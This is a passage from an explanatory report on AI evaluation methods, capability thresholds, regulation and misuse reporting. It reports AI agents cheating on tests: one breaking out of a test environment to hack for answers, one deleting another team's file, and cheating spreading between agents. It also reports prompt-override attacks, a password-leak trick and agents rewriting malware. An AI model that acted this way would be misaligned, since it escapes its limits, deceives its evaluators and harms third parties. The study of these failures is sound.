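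The participants came from the same countries as in July, plus the EU. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran every test and had a third model grade the answers. People at the participating institutes then regraded the answers.

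The AI grader and the people disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in some other languages. The Japanese team broke down the results for one set of 400 prompts. These are the numbers of answers that each grader found unacceptable:

| | AI grader | People | Missed by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 | 81 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 30 | 19 |

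Here the same answers from the same model produced two safety scores. The AI grader rejected about 10% of Model 1's answers as unacceptable, while the human graders rejected about 20%. The AI grader never rejected an answer that the human graders accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. Both the AI grader and the human graders rated Model 2 as safer than Model 1. The human graders could see the AI grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so independent graders might have disagreed more.

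Most disagreements occurred when a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, because the AI grader often accepted the warning as enough. In a French example, the prompt told a model not to reveal the password "Delta012" and later asked for the password. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The AI grader marked the secret as kept.

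Human graders also disagree. The French and English graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to be useful to an offender. But when a model's English answer and its answer in another language got different grades, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases.

Two evaluations of the same model can differ widely because their prompts are in different languages. Japanese prompts that tried to trick Model 1 into ignoring its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the English versions. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of this weakness.

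Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems, running the models slightly differently. The February exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on a French set of prompts. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

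Agents were even harder to grade. In the other half of the July 2025 test, Singapore ran two models, A and B, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others tested whether it would leak private data. Human graders judged that Model A behaved safely on 46% of tasks on average and Model B on 23%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders usually failed it because it had started, while an AI grader might pass it because it hadn't finished.

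Part of the problem was that the AI grader's prompt required it to work out whether a task was malicious before judging the agent, although the organisers already knew which tasks were malicious. France wrote a version without that step and tried it with another model. South Korea varied the randomness of Model A and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were usually safer, with one exception that may have been a grading error.

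### Refusals, broken tests and altered models

A model can score low on a chemistry test because it refuses questions about explosives, even if it knows the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to say whether the developer's safeguards were on and to check the transcripts for refusals. A developer can switch its safeguards off for its own tests, but an outsider using the public version often cannot, so their scores may differ for this reason alone.

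In a safety test, by contrast, a model with poor skills can look dangerous. The July 2025 organisers counted a refusal as a pass on malicious tasks and as a failure on harmless ones. On some of the harmless tasks, they also failed an agent that could not get its tools to work. These tool failures occurred in about 30% of harmless tasks in English, so a single pass rate mixes bad behaviour with poor skill. Seah and colleagues recommend a separate pass rate for each type of task.

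Sometimes the test itself is broken. UK AISI reports that the agents ran into faults in their test computers, such as missing files, on 13 to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults caused only some of those failures. In the fraud and privacy tests, a simulated search tool did not accept the real tool's commands, which the agents kept typing.

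The model itself may also differ slightly between evaluations. Companies that host an open model often store its numbers with less precision to save money, or limit how much text it can take in. The Network warns that the same model can be noticeably weaker on one company's servers than on another's. It advises evaluators to record the version and the host, and to run a few questions first to check whether the results roughly match the developer's.

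### When the answers leak

If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering answers, and will score lower when another evaluator uses new questions. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good.

An agent can also find the answers during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and found it in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

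In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating inflates scores. He ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every transcript for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the overall pass rate was as much as five times the rate without cheating. So the same run can get two very different scores, depending on whether the evaluator reads the transcripts.

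Kouremetis compares this with earlier estimates of cheating on Cybench:

| Estimate | Share that involved cheating |
|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% of all runs |
| The Meerkat study | 3.4% of successful runs |
| Kouremetis | 37.1% of successful runs |

The estimates use different denominators, but that explains little of the gap. If 41.5% of runs succeed and 37.1% of those involve cheating, then 15.4% of all runs succeed and involve cheating, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, in what the agents could access, and in how well each team detected cheating. NIST warns that its method may have missed cases.

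Kouremetis also points out that Anthropic reported a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench for its model Claude Opus 4.6, without a check for cheating. The model may well have reached that score without cheating, but nobody can tell from the pass rate.

Telling the models not to cheat and stating explicit penalties cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but for four models a warning increased it. An evaluator who adds a warning may therefore get a score less affected by cheating for most models, but will learn less about how they behave without one.

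### Grade alike, prompt freely

In July 2026 the Network turned these lessons into its first guidance document, written for outside evaluators. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide to running automated tests of language models. NIST published the draft in early 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft starts with the purpose of a test and mainly covers tests of ability. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, their comments on the draft, Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right, because a model can be accurate on average and still fail unpredictably.

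The Network's central rule is to grade all models' answers the same way but let prompts and settings vary when testing what each model can do. Under this rule, the two gaps in the 2024 pilot need different treatment. The institutes extracted the final answers to the mathematics problems in different ways, which was a grading error they had to fix. On SQuAD2.0 they used different prompts, which is acceptable as long as each institute says what it did.

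When evaluators adapt the prompt, the score also depends on their skill, time and budget. A team that gives up early will report a lower score. Tuning too much carries the opposite risk, that the prompt fits only the scored questions. To limit this risk, the Network suggests dividing the tasks into three groups. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune their settings on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and take the final score from the remaining 20 to 30%.

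These proportions are a rule of thumb, and they suit large tests better than small ones. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final score would be based on 8 to 12 of them, and a single task would move it by 8 to 12 points. An evaluator with a small test has to choose between a noisy score and one that tuning may have inflated. Publishing results for several prompts, as the institutes did in the pilot, at least shows how much the choice of prompt affects the score.

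The document does not cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, or estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Nor does it cover "human uplift" studies, which measure whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also leaves out agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. The guidance therefore fits the 2024 pilot well but does not directly cover most of what the Network tested in 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

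The document doesn't cover how to interpret scores, which matters most to anyone who has to act on one. Two evaluators can follow it exactly, report 73% and 83% for the same model, and find no guidance in it on which figure to compare with a safety threshold.

### One tester, one scale

Another way to make scores comparable is for one organisation to test every model in the same way. METR does this with its time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. They first timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the time horizon where the curve crosses 50%. In a simple form, the curve is

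chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of twelve-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

METR's scale is in human working time, so it can put an old model and a new one on the same graph even when the old one fails nearly every long task and the new one passes nearly every short one. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve.

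The common method made the two models comparable, but the second figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the newer model had become almost too good for the test. The test had few very long tasks that could still challenge it, and for many of those METR had only estimated how long a person would take.

A tester can add harder tasks, but that changes the scale. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of the rate of AI progress then rose considerably (*METR time horizons now 10x year*). For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time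 horizon measured on the new tasks therefore can't be compared directly with the twelve hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached on the old ones.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. In the November update, models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A different choice of tasks could therefore have made the same models look much weaker.

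The security company Gray Swan tested models for cheating in a similar way in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each version repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA, and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

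| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so a gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% must come mainly from the models. The gap between the two OpenAI models, 0.8% to 1.1%, may not, because even with 1,000 runs each it would be a difference of only three runs.

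These rates describe behaviour in Gray Swan's scenarios and may not hold elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. A model that rarely cheats alone could therefore cheat much more often in a team.

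Testers also define cheating differently. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted area or breaks an explicit rule. Gray Swan also counts agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that UK AISI found cheating attempts by every leading model it tested. This is consistent with Gray Swan's low rates for some models, because a model that cheats once in a hundred runs has still tried to cheat.

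## Who decides when an AI model has become dangerous?

A hospital laboratory takes its breakpoints from EUCAST or CLSI and gains nothing from reporting an isolate as susceptible or resistant. An AI developer usually writes its own capability thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, and then sells the model. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on parts of this process, but none of these laws sets the level of capability at which a model counts as too dangerous.

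### Three frameworks side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from September 2025. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The table shortens the wording of the thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
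|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Biology, higher | Replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people | None |
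| Cyberattack | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this without people against many well-defended critical systems | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation | High: equals giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated research, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |

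The companies also differ in how they reach a decision and what they do afterwards:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test results and other evidence, weighed in a written Risk Report, with no fixed pass mark | Automated tests, followed by closer study where needed | Early-warning tests with an alert level below the threshold |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and an independent trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety councils |
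| What follows | Safeguards that depend on the threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A response plan, and a written safety case before release |

Everyone in the middle row works for the developer. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, have to approve a Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

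Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack capability, so a model that is very good at hacking can trigger safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind without reaching any threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic can still hold a model back for other reasons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the argument that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own to need a threshold, but still finds the omission odd.

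OpenAI has already had to apply Critical, its highest cyber level. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but later announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. A developer may have to say this because a model did something alarming, or because the model passed every test and the company had no harder ones. When OpenAI adopted the two levels, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical rating.

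Anthropic has had the same trouble with AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but it admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

### Help compared with what?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biology thresholds look almost the same, since both concern help with existing weapons for people with basic technical training. But a model's help is the difference between a person's success rate with the model and without it, so it depends on what the person could have used instead.

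Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 2% chance of completing some task with the tools of 2021, 8% with today's search engines and free AI models, and 10% with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was in 2021, but only a quarter more likely than it is with the tools the novice already has. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. For its higher biology threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it gives no baseline year for the lower one. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm the model adds in particular scenarios.

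A baseline fixed in the past becomes harder to measure, because nobody can now recruit novices who have only the tools of 2021. A baseline that moves with the market is worse, because it hides risk that builds up across models. If each model raises the risk by 25%, none looks dangerous compared with the one before it, but after ten models the risk is more than nine times as high.

The thresholds themselves have changed often, as these revisions show:

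| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added an AI-research threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now led to more testing instead of automatic safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Split the AI-research threshold in two and added a weapons threshold for state programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped its Low and Medium levels and stopped tracking persuasion |
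| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Made clear that "doubling" means AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Ruled out a crossing when progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

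The February 2026 rewrite also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers stop and others carry on, the least careful set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors.

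Anthropic keeps a dated list of these changes, so a reader can find out which wording applied to which model. But unlike a laboratory with stored MICs, an outsider usually can't apply the new threshold to the old evidence.

### Biology: two judgements and a trial

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower biology threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

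The lower threshold concerns many people with, say, an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known weapon. The higher one concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that wants to make a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Without the model's help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model could teach beginners well and still be useless to the team, so passing a test for the lower threshold is weak evidence about whether a model has reached the higher one.

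No single test decides whether a model has become dangerous. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It first switched on its stronger protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The evidence included a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The difference is large, but the graders scored only written plans, and someone with a good plan may still be unable to produce a working weapon.

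Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people at the laboratory bench. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. The main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

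The trial showed no sign of a benefit from AI, but nine successes were too few to detect a moderate one. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. A six-point advantage would mean that AI almost doubled the completion rate.

The individual tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong's team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, but the trial is strong evidence only against a very large effect.

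These results are consistent with Anthropic's decision of May 2025. The paper trial measured planning, while the laboratory trial measured whether people could do difficult work by hand. Anthropic was also taking a precaution, which requires much less evidence than showing that the model was dangerous.

By September 2026, when Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 system card, the models in the trial were more than a year old. The trial can't show that a newer model is safe, but it is still useful in three ways. The internet group's success rate is a baseline for novices without AI, and it will probably change slowly because it depends so much on manual skill. A team could reuse the tasks and marking with new models to see whether the gap between novices with and without AI has widened. The trial also gives a reason, at least until someone repeats it, not to infer success in a laboratory from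 high scores on written biology questions.

It provides almost no evidence about the higher threshold. A trial of that threshold would need well-funded teams of experts, few of whom are available to recruit, and a harmless substitute for inventing a weapon. Any judgement about Mythos 5.2 therefore has to rely much more on written tests and experts' opinions than a judgement about novices does.

The safeguards that a threshold triggers also have to work. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time, so it changed its past risk rating for known weapons. During those months, a correct decision about the threshold gave less protection than the company believed.

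### AI research: the disputed threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

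Anthropic illustrates the doubling with numbers. Suppose that in a normal year the company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81 = 3 × 27

If computing power still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this requires roughly ten times as much work from researchers. She assumes that methods must improve two to three times as fast, and that progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, work must then rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten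 because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The estimate is rough, but it shows why the April 2026 clarification mattered. If "doubling" had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the company would have passed the threshold long ago.

The dispute then developed over a few months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
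| 15 July | Date at which Anthropic's August Risk Report assesses its models |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its own assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, though it is uncertain |
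| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but found that the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

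The criticism of the August report was about a number close to the limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in its private version and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

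Anthropic had revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. The change probably didn't decide the outcome, although the timing looks awkward, because it excludes companies whose progress is steady or slowing, and Anthropic's was speeding up.

For its wider assessment, METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training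 compute did not cause it.

An estimate of 1.9 with that interval can't settle whether the true figure is above or below two. It is the same problem as an isolate whose MIC lies beside a breakpoint, except that nobody can repeat the year. The three companies' thresholds would also classify a developer with this result differently:

| Threshold | What it takes | A developer at 1.9 times |
|---|---|---|
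| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate | Too close to call |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "Substantially" faster than in the past | Probably crossed, but the word has no number |
| OpenAI, High | A good assistant for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Almost certainly crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Not crossed by this measure |

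A news report that a company has "crossed its AI-research threshold" means little unless it gives the company's name and the date of its policy. News reports can also leave out the uncertainty in a result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

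The public can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a fair concern because a list of what makes research faster is useful to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none, and suggests that Congress ask to see the rest.

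METR was also there by invitation. It took no payment but acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. Outside testing before a release can depend even more on the company. For its check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

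On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on what it had observed in current models. This is consistent with its statement the day before about Mythos 5.2, which concerned that model rather than the company's direction. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report and was not speaking for METR, had already concluded from the public evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

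There is a strong argument for acting on expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic had told investors that it had noticed an acceleration only afterwards, so waiting for firm observations would probably have meant acting late. But an expectation is much harder to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say in the prospectus which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

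The consequences are unclear too. Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers that model. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, that duty may not apply yet. Anthropic says it is still working out the implications.

### What governments require

Companies wrote their frameworks first, and GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them. As a result, the laws mostly require developers to have thresholds and follow a process.

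The EU goes furthest. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers who sign it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, they must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The developer defines measurable levels of each risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must test the model using prompting and tools as good as those a realistic attacker would have. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

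The developer still chooses the risk levels, so two companies can set different levels and both comply. The Code does fill some gaps in companies' policies, though. For example, Anthropic's own policy has no cyberattack threshold, but in Europe the company needs to set a risk level for cyberattack, which it can do in a separate document.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define their thresholds and judge whether a model has reached one. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in it. They don't have to use outside evaluators or meet any particular standard, but the state can fine them for breaking their own framework. A vague framework is therefore safer for a company than a precise one, because it is harder to break.

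New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027 and imposes much the same requirements. The amendments removed a ban in the legislature's original version on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state's courts a say in what counts as too dangerous.

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which has become law, would move the decision further from the companies. Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to stop dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. They differ in how early the government would act. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies and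 allow limits on the speed of progress, though most of it would start only after 18 months. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to decide case by case what was dangerous.

Less has been settled internationally. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, but they don't say when testing is appropriate, who should do it or what result should stop a release. They also didn't agree on common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

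### Common thresholds or the developer's own?

Anthropic itself argues for common rules. It says developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which safety arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Competition already affects developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations depend on what others do. If the same threshold applied to every developer, none could use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse for weaker safeguards.

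A separate problem is that developers grade their own models. When a figure lies between 1.5 and 2.8 and the limit is 2, the company has to judge which side of the limit it falls on, with billions of dollars at stake. Even an honest developer may find the reassuring reading more convincing. Anthropic's decision of 10 November went against its apparent interest, which counts in its favour. But a company issuing a prospectus also has a reason to disclose risks early, because investors can sue over omissions.

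Developers who set their own thresholds can change them quickly, and they have needed to. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It then revised its AI-research threshold twice in the five months after February 2026, and says the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize". If a regulator had written the February wording into law, companies could still be arguing about whether it meant progress or productivity. Developers also know more than regulators about what their models can do. Separate frameworks can also catch different dangers. OpenAI's, for example, covers cyberattacks.

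These arguments apply less well to judging whether a model has crossed a threshold than to writing the threshold. A company can remain free to improve its definitions while someone else checks the evidence, with a legal right to see it and publish the conclusion. METR has shown that outsiders can do this work in eleven weeks, although Anthropic could have refused them access. Eleven weeks is too long to review every release this way, but short enough for a report published every three to six months.

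Common wording seems easiest to achieve for known biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI already describe nearly the same person and the same kind of weapon, and they could agree on a baseline year and a set of laboratory tasks without changing much else. For AI research, an agreed number would be premature while the best available estimate changes from 1.9 to 1.4 depending on whose models the analyst includes.

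## What do we know about AI misuse across companies and countries?

A capability threshold concerns what a model could help someone do. Evidence of what people have actually done with AI models comes from reports by AI companies, databases compiled from the news, and a few legal reporting duties. These sources describe many individual crimes and propaganda campaigns in detail, but they can't yet show whether misuse is becoming more common or whether criminals prefer one company's models to another's.

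### What each source counts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the longest of the recent company reports, came out on 10 September and covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security software detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

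OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a collection of cases, appeared in February. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that campaigned covertly against American data centres. OpenAI reported two more cases in August. One was a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The other was a Russian campaign to promote a self-described expert community in Israel, covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

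Google has a wider view because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. The latest edition, from 16 November, also covers misuse of other companies' tools. Microsoft is also a security company and reports on hackers in that role.

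Public databases depend mostly on journalists. The AI Incident Database records harms and near harms from AI systems in use, whether or not anyone meant to cause them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents the database added from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence for 25 and sexual imagery for 12. Others involve robotaxis or lawyers who cited fake court cases that an AI model had generated, so not all 148 incidents are misuse.

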